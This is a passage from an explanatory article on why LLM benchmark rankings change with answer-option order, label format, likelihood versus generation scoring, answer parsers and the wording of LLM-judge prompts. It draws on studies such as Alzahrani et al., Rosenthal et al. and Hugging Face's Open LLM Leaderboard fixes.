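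A real benchmark would not put every answer at D, so this is also a stress test, but it is useful for comparing the strength of the bias across models. GPT-3.5 has a gap of 13.3 points between its best and worst letters. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on newer models that answered without written reasoning. The gap was 3.6 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4. Two models only a few points apart could still change places if the answer key were skewed toward some letters.

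### Position or label?

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attributed the effect to the position of the options. Zheng and colleagues objected that the earlier study had tested only two models and had never separated an option's position from its letter. Their own experiments suggested that the letter was the main cause.

They measured bias through recall. A model's recall for A is the share of questions with correct answer A that it gets right, and an unbiased model should have similar recalls for all four letters. The standard deviation of the four recalls, which they call RStd, is therefore low for an unbiased model. GPT-3.5 had an RStd of 5.5 on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues then changed the prompt in two ways:

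- They shuffled the labels, so that the list might run B, D, A, C. A preference for a place can no longer show up as a preference for a letter. RStd barely moved, to 5.1.
- They removed the labels and had the model write out the option it chose. Only a preference for a place can remain. RStd fell to 1.0.

Both results suggest label bias in GPT-3.5, but the evidence for other models was less clear. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias without labels, and LLaMA-2-70B's bias increased slightly on MMLU. Without labels, Zheng and colleagues also had to score the open models by comparing the probabilities of whole options instead of single letters, which could explain part of the change in bias.

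Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the experiment of shuffling options together with their labels on 11 models and judged the results inconclusive. RStd rose by 15.2 for one model and fell by 9.0 for another. When they replaced the letters with rare characters that have no natural order, the models still favoured some options over others. Both biases probably exist, and their relative strength probably varies with the model and the task.

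The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because replacing the labels A to D with other symbols cannot remove a preference for the first option. It may not remove label bias either. With digits as labels, GPT-3.5's RStd on MMLU fell from 5.5 to 3.8, but with "(A)" to "(D)" it rose to 8.1. *ABCD* (2026) proposes giving every option the same label, having the model write out its choice, and then matching that text to the options. The labels then no longer distinguish the options, though the options are still listed in some order.

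### Eleven models on an altered MMLU

Alzahrani and colleagues measured how such changes affect a whole leaderboard. They ran 11 open models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Phi families under more than 22 settings, mostly on MMLU, and repeated some of the work on ARC-Challenge. The settings included different scoring methods, which also reordered the models. The table shows how many of the 55 pairs of models changed order.

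| Change to the prompt | Questions | Pairs swapped | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options shuffled, letters left in order | 300 | 12 | 0.56 |
| Options shuffled together with their letters | 14,042 | 3 | 0.89 |
| Letters replaced by common signs (such as & and #) | 14,042 | 11 | 0.60 |
| Letters replaced by rare characters (such as œ and §) | 14,042 | 10 | 0.64 |
| Correct answer always at A | 14,042 | 15 | 0.45 |
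| Correct answer always at B | 14,042 | 13 | 0.53 |
| Correct answer always at C | 14,042 | 13 | 0.53 |
| Correct answer always at D | 14,042 | 4 | 0.85 |
| Five examples taken from other subjects | 14,042 | 1 or 2 | 0.96 or 0.93 |
| "Correct Answer:" for "Answer:", with five examples | 14,042 | 0 | 1.00 |

These are plain tau values. Alzahrani and colleagues say they use the rescaled version described earlier, but the figures they print match plain tau when recomputed from their scores. For example, the first row's 0.564 is (43 − 12)/55. Their threshold of 0.75 for a major shift is therefore best read as plain tau too, equivalent to about seven swapped pairs.

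The shuffling result in the first row is the easiest to overinterpret. Yi-6b fell from 3rd place to 9th, and Llama2-13b-chat rose from 9th to 5th. The test used only three subjects of 100 questions each, which Alzahrani and colleagues had checked by hand. A score of 40% on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Before the shuffle, 19 questions separated 3rd place from 8th. Yi-6b answered 25 fewer questions correctly after the shuffle, which is a large drop, but it fell six places only because the models' scores were so close.

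On the full benchmark, with each letter moving along with its option, Yi-6b lost 3.4 points and fell one place, overtaken by a model that had been 0.01 points behind. This test is milder because the correct answer keeps its letter and changes only its place in the list. The two rows therefore differ in both noise and method, so the difference between their results cannot be attributed to either alone.

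The experiment that replaced the letters gives firmer evidence because it used all 14,042 questions. Every model lost accuracy. With the rare characters, Phi-2's accuracy dropped from 54.5 to 29.9 and its rank from 6th to 10th, while Llama2-70b lost only 2.8 points and stayed 2nd. Yi-6b fell from 3rd to 7th. RStd rose for most models, so the new labels did not make the test fairer. The new ranking partly reflects how well each model handles unfamiliar labels.

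The largest change in rank came from always placing the correct answer at A. Llama2-7b rose ten places, from last to first, narrowly ahead of the much larger Yi-34b. It scored 66.4, compared with 41.8 with the answers in their original positions. When the correct answer was always at D, it scored 23.4, below the 25 expected from guessing. The paper's abstract mentions shifts of only up to eight places.

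Small changes of wording hardly affected the ranking of the models. Removing the subject's name from the instruction moved most scores by less than half a point. Replacing the few-shot examples with trivial questions, or with questions from another subject, swapped at most three pairs of models. A ranking can therefore be sensitive to the answer options even when the text around them has little effect.

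Few-shot examples can do more harm when their answers form a pattern. Alzahrani and colleagues put the correct answers of all five examples at the same letter and reported drops of 12 to 28 points. These drops are overstated because they compare scores on the three hard subjects with scores on all of MMLU. Compared with its usual five-example score on those subjects, Llama2-7b fell from 33.3 to 22.0 when every example had answer A, while Yi-34b stayed within a point of its usual 49.3 for every letter. Li and colleagues found a clearer case in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Adding five examples from a published set widened the gap between its best and worst letters from 15.3 points to 56.9.

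### A suspicion of leakage

Alzahrani and colleagues suspected that some models rely on the familiar format because benchmark questions had leaked into their training data. A model that had memorised the correct letter, for instance, would lose that advantage when the options move. Their main example was Yi-6b, which lost several places under both rare labels and one of the other scoring methods. They contrasted it with Mistral-7b and Llama2-7b, models of similar size that they said never shifted more than one or two ranks, although Llama2-7b jumped from last to first.

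They could not check the suspicion because the developers had not published the training data. Yi-6b may instead have seen many other multiple-choice questions labelled A to D. Its score fell only slightly when the options moved together with their letters, so there is little sign that it had memorised the printed layout.

### Rotating the options

The usual remedy for position and label bias is *circular evaluation*, which asks each question once for every rotation of its options. *MMBench* (2023), a benchmark of questions about images, introduced it under that name. For the question about the liquid metal, the four orders are:

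```
copper, mercury, tin, zinc
zinc, copper, mercury, tin
tin, zinc, copper, mercury
mercury, tin, zinc, copper
```

Across the four orderings, each metal appears once in each position and once beside each letter. Always choosing A therefore selects four different metals and gives the correct answer, mercury, exactly once. A model that can identify the correct answer chooses mercury all four times, under a different letter each time.

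The evaluator can average the four results, which gives a model that always guesses A 25% on questions it does not know, the same as one that spreads its guesses evenly. A stricter rule, which *MMBench* uses, counts a question as right only if the model gets it right in every rotation. A model guessing at random passes with probability (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%. In the earlier example, Models X and Y would score 70 and 73 with averaging, and about 60 and 64 with the strict rule, wherever the original key put the answers. Running four rotations takes up to four times as much compute, though an evaluator using the strict rule can stop at the first wrong answer.

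Whether rotation is worth the extra runs depends on how close the models are. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found rankings broadly consistent between a single order and the strict version, and concluded that a single order is enough for a fair comparison. Ok and colleagues found that 15.4% of model pairs changed places from one rotation to another on benchmarks with at least three options. At that rate, a leaderboard of ten models would have about seven unsettled pairs out of 45. Their count includes pairs that were nearly tied, so some of the reversals are probably due to chance.

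Some corrections try to remove the bias with less computation than asking every question four times. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, resembles the contextual calibration described earlier, but it estimates the bias from real questions. Suppose a question has two options, mercury and tin. With mercury at A, a model gives A a probability of 0.78 and B 0.22. With the options swapped, it gives A 0.61 and B 0.39, so it chooses A both times. Each metal has appeared once at each letter, so the effect of the metals cancels in the geometric mean of a letter's two probabilities. Scaled to sum to 1, the means are 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, which is the model's bias. Dividing the second pair of probabilities by these means gives 0.61/0.70 = 0.87 for tin and 0.39/0.30 = 1.30 for mercury, and the model now chooses mercury in both orders. PriDe estimates this bias on a small part of the test, such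 as 5%, and uses the average to correct the rest.

Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with another correction, the reversal product. This method presents a question with its options in one order and then in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities and picks the option with the highest product. The middle column below shows the average gap in accuracy between the best and worst letters for the correct answer.

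| Correction | Gap between letters | Pairs of models that reverse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% |
| Reversal product | 8.2 points | 10.6% |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 points | 10.6% |

PriDe nearly halved the gap between letters but left the share of reversals unchanged. The answers that change with the order are less concentrated on one letter, but there are about as many of them. The reversal product reduces the number of answers that change, partly by making the model choose the same wrong option each time. The share of questions answered with the same wrong option under every rotation rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8. An evaluator who reported only consistency would count both increases as progress.

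Questions with options such as "All of the above" can stop making sense when their options are rotated. If each letter moves with its option, a reference such as "Both A and B" stays correct, but "All of the above" still makes no sense at the top of a list. Alzahrani and colleagues used all of MMLU, not just the three checked subjects, when they put every correct answer in the same position, so those tests may include some questions that no longer make sense.

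Rotation also does not correct for options whose wording hints at the answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid the questions of a legal test and asked three models to choose from the options alone. Averaging over all four positions of the correct answer changed the estimated success rates by at most 2.2 points, so the models were recognising something in the text of the options.

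### Forty-eight formats with rotation

Circular evaluation balances the order of the options but uses only one set of labels and one layout. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested whether rankings are stable under circular evaluation when the labels and layout change. They tested seven open models that read images and text, with language components of 3.8 to 7 billion parameters, on five sets of questions about images. They created 48 formats by combining four sets of labels (capitals, lower-case letters, digits and Roman numerals), four ways of setting off the label ("A:", "A.", "A)" and "(A)") and three separators between options (line break, comma and semicolon). Under each format, they asked every question in all its rotations and averaged the results.

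The rankings still changed, more on some benchmarks than on others. On HRBench-4K, which uses high-resolution images, Qwen2.5-VL came first in almost every format, though Qwen2-VL beat it by 1.1 points when the options were labelled with Roman numerals in double brackets and separated by commas. On A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about pictures, no model kept a stable rank. The table shows A-OKVQA scores for two formats that differ only in their labels. Both have a full stop after the label and a line break between options.

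| Model | A, B, C, D | I, II, III, IV |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV | 91.1 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Phi-4 | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.1 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-3 | 78.6 | 77.8 |

When the option labels change from letters to numerals, LLaVA-OV drops 31 points and falls from first place to last, while the other six models lose at most 4.5 points. The test asks each of its 1,145 questions in four rotations, so chance cannot explain a drop that large. Unreadable replies don't explain it either, because LLaVA-OV gave a valid label more than 99% of the time in both formats. Rotation balances the model's preferences among the four numerals, but it doesn't correct for the model being worse with numerals than with letters.

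Rosenthal and colleagues also tested larger models on V\*Bench, which has only 191 questions. Two small versions of GPT-5.2, nano and mini, each varied by 4.2 points across the 48 formats, but mini scored higher in all of them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter version in seven of the 48.

Tokenization explains part of the instability. Some tokenizers merge an opening bracket with the letter after it, so that "(A)" becomes "(A" and ")", and the plain token "A" that the model should reply with never appears in the prompt. In formats where this happened, average accuracy fell by 43.4 points for LLaVA-1.5, 30.6 for LLaVA-OV and 18.3 for Qwen2-VL. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better in these formats than in others. Gemma-3's tokenizer always keeps the letter separate, and its scores varied least.

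Much of that loss comes from how the replies were scored. Rosenthal and colleagues accepted only an exact match, so "A." or "A)" was marked wrong when the correct answer was "A". LLaVA-OV scored 42.4 and ranked sixth of seven with A-OKVQA's standard format, which uses lower-case letters in double brackets and line breaks between options. Only 47.5% of its replies were valid labels, and 89% of those were correct. If its other replies were about as accurate, a scorer that could parse them would have put LLaVA-OV back in first place.

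## How the answer is read and scored

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in the paper that introduced them. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* attributed the gap to the evaluation software. The leaderboard used lm-evaluation-harness, while Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. Stanford's HELM harness contained a third version of the test. Hugging Face ran eight models through all three, with five examples in each prompt.

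| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower with lm-evaluation-harness than with the original code, while Falcon-40B scored only 3.1 points lower, so Falcon-40B rose from third place to first. The three weakest models, which were close to guessing with the original code, gained between 7 and 10 points. Kendall's tau between the original and lm-evaluation-harness rankings is 0.64. The original and HELM rankings are more similar, with a tau of 0.86, and the two pairs ordered differently both involve models near the guessing level.

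The prompts differed slightly. The harness left out the opening line that names the subject and added "Question:" and "Choices:". Alzahrani and colleagues later found that removing the subject's name barely changes MMLU scores, so most of the gap probably came from the scoring. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model write a reply and accepted only the correct letter. The harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both the letter and the text of each option.

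Volunteers then changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to re-run the leaderboard, but MMLU scores from different sources were still not comparable. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford CRFM complained that developers were reporting scores from non-standard prompts, and gave Google's announcement of Gemini as an example. In response, it published results from one simple set of prompts, along with every prompt and prediction.

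### Four ways to score one question

There are three common kinds of likelihood scoring, which Alzahrani and colleagues call symbol, hybrid and cloze scoring. Symbol scoring lists the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of their labels. Hybrid scoring uses the same prompt but compares the probabilities of the options' texts. Cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt and measures how probable each is as a direct continuation of the question.

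The table applies all three to the question about the liquid metal, using invented probabilities. The first row shows the probabilities of the letters A to D.

| Scoring | Options listed? | copper | mercury | tin | zinc | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | yes | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | tin |
| Hybrid | yes | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.01 | mercury |
| Cloze | no | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.002 | copper |

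The first two rows show the same model given the same prompt. Its most probable next word is "mercury", but symbol scoring compares only the four letters, and C is the most probable of those. In the third row, the prompt does not include the options, and "copper" scores highest because it is a common word.

With generation scoring, the model writes its most probable reply, which might be "Mercury. A thermometer can contain it." A person would mark this correct. A scorer that accepts only an option letter at the start of the reply finds no answer, and one that looks for the first standalone capital letter finds the word "A" and records option A, copper.

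Symbol scoring can also be too generous. In an example from Hugging Face, a model's most probable next word after a biology question is "Zygote", which is not one of the options. The original MMLU code still gives the model the point if the correct letter is the most probable of the four, while HELM gives it no credit.

When a scorer compares whole texts, long options are at a disadvantage because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An option of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about 0.06 and loses to a one-token option with a probability of 0.10. Length normalization averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, so the long option counts as 0.5.

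A second correction, "unconditional normalization", adjusts for common words by dividing each option's probability by its probability after the word "Answer:" alone. If that second probability is 0.0006 for copper and 0.0001 for mercury, the ratios for the cloze row are 20 and 90, and the recorded answer changes to mercury. OpenAI used this correction for some of GPT-3's benchmarks. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) note in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* that papers rarely give such details.

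Alzahrani and colleagues scored their 11 models on MMLU with all three likelihood methods. Compared with symbol scoring, hybrid scoring changed the order of 8 of the 55 pairs of models (tau 0.71) and cloze scoring changed 13 (tau 0.53). Yi-6b ranked third with symbol scoring, fourth with hybrid and eighth with cloze.

The rankings reverse partly because the models' scores move closer together. The gap between the first and last models was 31.6 points with symbol scoring, 21.8 with hybrid and only 8.9 with cloze, so smaller changes in score were enough to reorder them. The number of reversals also depends on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, switching between cloze and symbol scoring reordered only four pairs of models.

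Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring because it reduces models' preference for particular answer letters. For Llama2-7b-chat, the standard deviation of recall across the four answer letters (RStd) fell from 16.1 to 3.5. But every model also lost accuracy, and a smaller letter bias does not show that the new ranking is correct.

### Listing the options

Unlike the other methods, cloze scoring leaves the answer options out of the prompt, which can favour models of a particular size. Almazrouei and colleagues at the Technology Innovation Institute tested three sizes of their Falcon model with and without the options in the prompt. In both cases they gave no examples and chose the answer by likelihood.

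| Benchmark | Options | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | not listed | 73.7 | 81.2 | 84.7 |
| ARC-Easy | listed | 33.3 | 80.5 | 94.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | not listed | 44.5 | 56.7 | 63.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | listed | 27.4 | 62.1 | 83.5 |
| OpenBookQA | not listed | 44.6 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| OpenBookQA | listed | 24.4 | 61.2 | 76.4 |

Listing the answer options raised the largest model's score on all three benchmarks and lowered the smallest model's, on two of them to about the level of guessing. On ARC-Challenge, the gap between these two models grew from 19 points to 56. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Falcon-180B trailed Falcon-40B by 0.4 points without the list and led by 15.2 with it.

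A likely reason is that the two prompts set different tasks. A model that sees the list can compare the options and reject weaker ones, but it must also match its choice to an item in the list, which seems to be beyond Falcon-7B. Without the list, the model judges each option alone, by how naturally it follows the question. A small model can do that reasonably well, and a large model has little chance to use its greater knowledge.

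Almazrouei and colleagues had no single setting that was fair to every competitor, so they copied the setup behind each one's published scores. They left the answer options out of the prompt for the comparison with Google's PaLM models and listed them on ARC for the comparison with GPT-4.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

These results raise the possibility that models' answers vary less across formats than their scores do. A model might give the same answer in every format while the scorer recognises it only in some. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the sensitivity to format reported in earlier studies.

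They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote 12 templates for each benchmark, and they used all 12 rather than picking the ones that caused the most trouble. They scored the models once in the usual way and once with an LLM judge. For multiple choice, the usual way was likelihood scoring, which they applied only to the open models. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and marked whether the reply matched the answer.

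To compare rankings, Hua and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. Like Kendall's tau it runs from −1 to 1, but it is based on how many places each model moves:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.8. The first two columns of figures in the table average ρ over all pairs of templates. The last column comes from a separate check by human graders.

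| Benchmark | ρ, usual scoring | ρ, LLM judge | Questions with correctness unchanged over 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | none | 0.81 | 88% |

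On ARC-Challenge with likelihood scoring, changing the labels from "A:" to "(1)" exactly reversed the order of the four open models. Gemma-2-9B scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. The scores of two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the first Mistral-7B-Instruct, also varied much less with the judge, so newer training alone does not explain the improvement.

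Some of the instability under likelihood scoring probably came from templates that don't suit that method. Five of the 12 multiple-choice templates ask for a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option", before the answer. Likelihood scoring uses the probabilities directly after the prompt, where a model following the template would write "I" rather than the answer. An evaluator using likelihood scoring would not normally choose such a template.

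The judge read replies that the models wrote, while likelihood scoring used no replies, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement on multiple-choice questions needed a judge and how much came from letting the models write. On MATH, a rule-based parser that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so a good parser can be enough.

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the table compares the same four open models under both kinds of scoring. Hua and colleagues also report higher correlations for the judge when all seven models are included: 0.95 on ARC-Challenge, 0.94 on OpenBookQA and 0.90 on GPQA. The commercial models are well ahead of the open ones, so adding them creates many pairs that no template is likely to reverse. This raises the correlation without making the order of close pairs more stable.

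Among the four open models, the ranking on GPQA remained unstable even with the judge. GPQA has only 198 questions, so one answer is worth about half a percentage point, and some of the changes in rank may be between nearly tied models. But human graders found that the answers themselves also changed with the template. They marked Gemma-2-9B's replies to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates, and on 24 of those questions the model was right with at least one template and wrong with at least one other.

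Twelve independent guesses among four options would all be correct or all be wrong only about 3% of the time, so Gemma-2 was far from answering at random. But no scorer can remove differences that arise because the model changed its answer. Over all six benchmarks, correctness changed on 27% of the questions. A model's total can still stay almost constant, because the questions it starts getting wrong under a different template are offset by others it starts getting right.

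The 12 templates also leave out several of the changes that had the largest effects elsewhere. They vary the wording, the labels and the requested form of the reply, but not the order of the options. The multiple-choice prompts contain no few-shot examples, so the templates can't test a change in the delimiter between examples. A judge also wouldn't have stopped LLaVA-OV from falling from first place to last in Rosenthal and colleagues' tests on images, because its replies with Roman numerals were readable but often wrong.

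### Replies that a parser cannot read

Generation scoring fails most visibly when a reply contains the right answer in a form the parser cannot extract. For each model and benchmark, *Format Sensitivity Index* separately reports the spread in accuracy across templates (the Format Sensitivity Index, or FSI) and the spread in parseability (the Parseability Sensitivity Index, or PSI). Parseability is the share of replies from which the parser can extract an answer.

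The study used four models, seven benchmarks with 200 questions each, five templates and five runs per question, for a total of 140,000 replies. The five templates asked for a bare answer, strict JSON, named fields with markers around them, named fields without markers, and reasoning followed by an answer.

| Model | Mean FSI | Mean PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
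| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

With the JSON template, 85.3% of Phi-4's replies opened with a code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code in Markdown. The parser could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. The prompt prohibited Markdown, so Phi-4 did break an instruction. But its score is not a useful measure of its knowledge. Guessing would score far higher, since six of the seven benchmarks offer between two and five possible answers.

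With the model, benchmark and template held constant, ten more points of parseability went with about eight more points of accuracy. This link is partly built in, because a reply that cannot be parsed counts as wrong. The set-up also limited every reply to 24 tokens, even with the template that requested reasoning first, so some replies may have ended before the answer. The indices therefore apply to these models with this parser and token limit, and a more tolerant set-up could give Phi-4 a much smaller spread.

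In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found a similar fault in their own evaluation and could measure it directly because they had kept the replies. They gave five small models 500 ARC-Challenge questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their scorer accepted a reply only if the reply or its last line began with the correct letter. Average accuracy was 14.2%, compared with 79.6% for prompts that didn't ask for reasoning.

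They then scored the replies in two other ways. In the first, they searched the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is". In the second, they added a cue for the answer after the reasoning and had the model write one more token, which had to be A, B, C or D.

| Model | Correct letter comes first | Search for answer phrases | Model adds a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.4 | 71.0 | 89.6 |
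| Phi-4-mini | 18.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 19.8 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.8 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| *Average* | *14.2* | *75.5* | *80.8* |

Qwen ranked fourth with the first scorer, last with the second and first with the third. It often repeated itself while reasoning until it reached the length limit, which made the text search unreliable, but the model could still choose a letter. Each model's reasoning was the same under every scorer, so the ranking changed because of how the answer was obtained afterward.

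Karmakar and Chatterjee also report a 47.1-point drop in accuracy that is unrelated to this scoring fault. It occurred for Llama-3.2-3B on AG News, a test of sorting news items by topic, when they moved the task instruction away from the text it referred to. This change lowered the accuracy of all five models by 6.1 to 47.1 points on AG News and SST-2, a test of labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative. On SST-2, Gemma-3-4B fell from first place to fourth. Accuracy on the two reasoning benchmarks hardly changed.

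One possible explanation, which Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest but did not test, is that a single sentence without an instruction beside it can look like text to continue rather than classify. In their results, a faulty scorer caused the collapse on ARC-Challenge, but the drop on the classification tests came from a change to the prompt.

### When the judge's prompt changes

An LLM judge can understand an answer despite code fences or unexpected phrasing, but someone has to word the judge's own prompt. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the effect of changing that wording. They took existing judge prompts and had a language model write four paraphrases of each. For example, in one prompt the judge decides whether a response is "understandable", which a paraphrase changes to "clear and easy to comprehend". Human annotators confirmed that the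 task stayed much the same across versions.

Subasic and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Judges had a kappa of 0.89 when they received an identical prompt five times, but averaged only 0.40 across different wordings. Human annotators given the same sets of wordings reached 0.80.

They then had a judge score four models under all five wordings, with 100 replies per task, and compared the resulting rankings.

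| What the judge scored | Mean tau between wordings | Paraphrases that changed the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (DailyDialog) | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Dialogue (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
| Dialogue (Persona) | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
| Correctness of answers about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |

On the DailyDialog conversations, rewording never changed the ranking. On SQuAD v2, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and the Qwen model anywhere from first to last. Surprisingly, the ranking was less stable for correctness, the more objective quality. Perhaps the four models were nearly equally good at answering questions about a passage, so a few changed marks could reorder them.

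Agreement on individual replies does not predict how stable a ranking will be. The DailyDialog ranking used the judge prompts for general response quality, for which kappa averaged only 0.28 across the judges and datasets, compared with 0.47 for correctness. A judge can change many marks without reordering the models if the changes affect all models about equally or if the models are far apart.

This weakens the case for LLM judges, but it does not overturn the results of Hua and colleagues. Their judge only had to decide whether a reply matched a known answer, while the SQuAD judge gave a mark from 1 to 5. On GPQA, their judge and the human graders agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.98. On NarrativeQA, where answers can be phrased in many ways, kappa was 0.67. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge changed no model's average by more than 0.8 points. They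 did not test a reworded judge prompt.

Subasic and colleagues report that yes-or-no judgments are steadier than marks on a scale. The original prompt agreed with the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of yes-or-no cases, but in only 44.0% of cases marked on a scale. The gap is partly because five yes-or-no verdicts always produce a majority, whereas 41% of the cases with a scale had none. Once they corrected for agreement by chance, the yes-or-no judgments were slightly less consistent than the marks. The yes-or-no judgments also concerned qualities such as whether a response was interesting, so they are weak evidence about matching a reply to a known answer.

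Judges that compare two replies and choose the better one are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tried two equivalent prompts on ten questions, with 20 trials each. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same reply under both prompts on eight of the ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for this sensitivity, includes prompts that differ as little as "Answer A or B only" and "Reply with A or B". All of its templates for comparing replies label them A and B, so the judge is answering a two-option multiple-choice question and may have the same position and label biases as the models it is judging.

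Subasic and colleagues propose running several wordings of the prompt and keeping a verdict only if more than half of them produce it. On one dataset, this raised the correlation with human marks from 0.42 for the original prompt to 0.63. Some of that gain probably comes from leaving out the cases without a majority, which are likely to be the hardest to judge. Averaging the five marks, which keeps every case, gave 0.54.

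### Whether the wrong format should cost points

When a model gives the right answer in the wrong form, the evaluator has to decide what the benchmark should measure. This question arose on the Open LLM Leaderboard with MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult competition problems. The harness required every reply to end with the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." and the few-shot examples showed this form.

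In the leaderboard forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked why that model scored so far below its base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The staff replied that the harness did not count mathematically correct answers that lacked the required sentence. They defended the rule, saying that the examples in the prompt showed the expected form and that the method followed an established version of the test. After SandInTheDunes raised the same complaint in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the staff noted that instruction-trained Llama 3.1 models also had the problem.

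The leaderboard later changed how it scored answers. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the strict rule as a problem if the aim is to measure a model's mathematical ability. The team re-scored all 3,751 models that users had submitted, using a more capable parser. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. Scores for the DeepSeek family almost tripled, mainly because those models put their answers in a box, a common convention in typeset mathematics that the old parser could not read. The top 20 on MATH-Hard changed completely, and many models rose 200 or more places on the leaderboard, although the first four places overall stayed the same.

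Some of these gains do not involve a model that failed to follow a format. The old parser also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers and could not read a percentage sign, an interval or a matrix. These are the evaluator's errors and should not count against the model under any definition of ability. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports another such error in the leaderboard's earlier test of school mathematics, where the harness cut off each reply at the first colon and so lowered the scores of models that wrote at length.

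Scoring is harder when the model really did ignore the requested format. If a company's software accepts only bare JSON, it can't use Phi-4's fenced replies, however good the answers are, and a benchmark for that purpose should count them as failures. But developers can remove code fences automatically, and some providers offer a mode that forces valid JSON. With either fix, the failure hardly matters. There is even less reason to penalise it in a test of mathematics or general knowledge.

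How strictly a scorer treats format can change which model ranks first. Suppose Model X solves 80% of the problems but uses the required sentence in only 80% of its replies, whether or not the answer is right. Model Y solves 70% and always uses the sentence. A scorer that accepts only the required sentence gives X 64% and Y 70%, while one that finds the answer in any reply gives X 80% and Y 70%. A single strict score doesn't show whether a model lost points for wrong answers or for wrong format. Reporting accuracy under the tolerant scorer alongside the share of replies in the required form would let readers choose according to their purpose.

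Calculating accuracy over only the parseable replies can overstate a model's accuracy. It works in this example because X's format errors are unrelated to problem difficulty. But if a model hits the output limit before answering its hardest problems, those problems are excluded from its score.

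## When score changes reverse a ranking

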